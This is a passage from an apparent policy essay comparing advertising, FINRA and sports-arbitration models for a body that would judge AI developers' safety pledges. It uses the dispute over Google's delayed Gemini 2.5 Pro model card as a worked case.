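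An AI tribunal could go further and exclude developers' employees, which would also reduce its antitrust risk. It might keep about 20 experts on retainer and bar them from working for developers during their terms. Between cases, they could answer developers' questions about what a pledge requires, as the British advertising system does thousands of times a year. If the tribunal published the answers without naming the company, it would build up something like precedent without waiting for breaches.

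Sports arbitration has a way to avoid delay at the Olympics. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) has sent a temporary division to every Games since 1996, with arbitrators on site who aim to decide cases within 24 hours, so that wrongly excluded athletes can still compete. The questions are usually narrow, such as whether an athlete met the qualifying rules.

A fast ruling can let someone go ahead before a tribunal has decided whether they broke the rules, as happened with the Russian skater Kamila Valieva. In February 2022, a CAS panel at the Olympics let her compete despite a positive drug test, because it had to decide only whether to suspend her provisionally. Almost two years later, another CAS panel found that she had broken the doping rules and banned her for four years. Sports officials could strike out her results and give the medals to other skaters. But if a fast panel let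 a dangerous AI model launch and a slower panel later found a breach, the second ruling could not undo the harm the model had already done.

That is an argument for ruling before release wherever possible. A developer could send the panel a short list of the steps it had promised to take before launch, with evidence that it had taken them. The panel would check the list within days and publish its finding on launch day. To limit the antitrust risk, it would not block the release, so a developer could still launch with a finding against it. Experts can quickly check whether promised steps happened, and the panel would leave most arguments about how dangerous the model was to somebody else, but it would miss anything the developer hid.

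The developers would also have to stop changing the rules during a case. The World Anti-Doping Agency revises its Code about every six years, which would be far too slow for AI, but a developer could keep its safety framework unchanged for a year at a time, except to make it stricter. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge suggests that developers would resist this more than any of the other reforms.

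### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

A real accusation shows how the designs would differ. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. It published a card in mid-April and added more detail on 28 April. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter on 29 August accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) organised the letter, which relies on the eighth Seoul undertaking.

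Google denied the accusation. "We're fulfilling our public commitments", a spokesperson told TIME, adding that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google also told the magazine that the institute had received the model only after its release.

On the wording of the pledge alone, a careful panel might well have cleared Google. The eighth undertaking includes the words "if at all", sets no deadline and does not mention model cards, and signatories may withhold sensitive information. Google had also labelled the March release experimental, so it could have argued that the full launch was still to come.

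The critics had a stronger argument about the pledge's purpose, since a safety report is much less useful to the public once people are using the model. They might also have done better under a different pledge. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that companies had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023, and again under a code that the G7 countries adopted. A tribunal that judged only the Seoul commitments would have had to ignore those promises.

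Suppose three bodies had existed in 2025 with authority to judge developers' pledges, each using the procedure of its model.

| Type of body | Who could complain | What it would decide | What would probably follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising-style | Rivals and campaign groups; under British rules, anyone, including the parliamentarians | Whether Google could show that it had kept its promise | A published ruling, and perhaps a recommendation to release future model cards at launch |
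| FINRA-style | Anyone could send a tip, but only the body's staff could bring a case | Whether Google had broken a rule on safety reports, if the body had one | A settlement with a fine, without an admission |
| CAS-style | Anyone could tip off a monitoring body, which would decide whether to take Google to the court | Whether there was a breach, and what consequence was proportionate | No hearing, because Google would have published the card before its deadline |

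The advertising-style body would have been the easiest for the parliamentarians to use, but its ruling would have changed little. Under the American timetable, a complaint made on release day would have been decided in early July, more than two months after the fuller card came out. The parliamentarians wrote five months after the release. By then the only useful remedy would have been a commitment about the next model, and an advertising body can recommend one but can't fine a company that ignores the recommendation.

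A FINRA-style body would have learned the most. Its staff could have demanded the launch schedule and internal messages, and found out whether Google had finished its safety tests by 25 March or whether the testing was late as well as the paperwork. The timing of the tests matters far more for safety than the date of a document. But the body would first have needed a rule on when a company must publish a model card. With such a rule, Google would have had little to contest and would almost certainly have settled.

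Under a CAS-style system, the case would not have reached the judges, because the World Anti-Doping Agency gives an organisation up to three months to correct even a critical failing, and Google published its first card in about three weeks. That deadline makes sense for a national agency that has to hire staff or change a law, but it would let an AI developer launch every model without a safety report and publish it a few weeks later, unless the monitoring body used its fast track.

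A panel that ruled before release would have handled the Gemini case better than any of these bodies. If the code had required a model card at launch, including for experimental releases open to the public, the panel could have quickly seen that there wasn't one. Google could then have delayed the launch for three weeks, or gone ahead with a published finding that it had broken its pledge. It would most likely have finished the card before launch. The panel would still have had to rely on the test results Google reported, unless its experts could check the underlying records.
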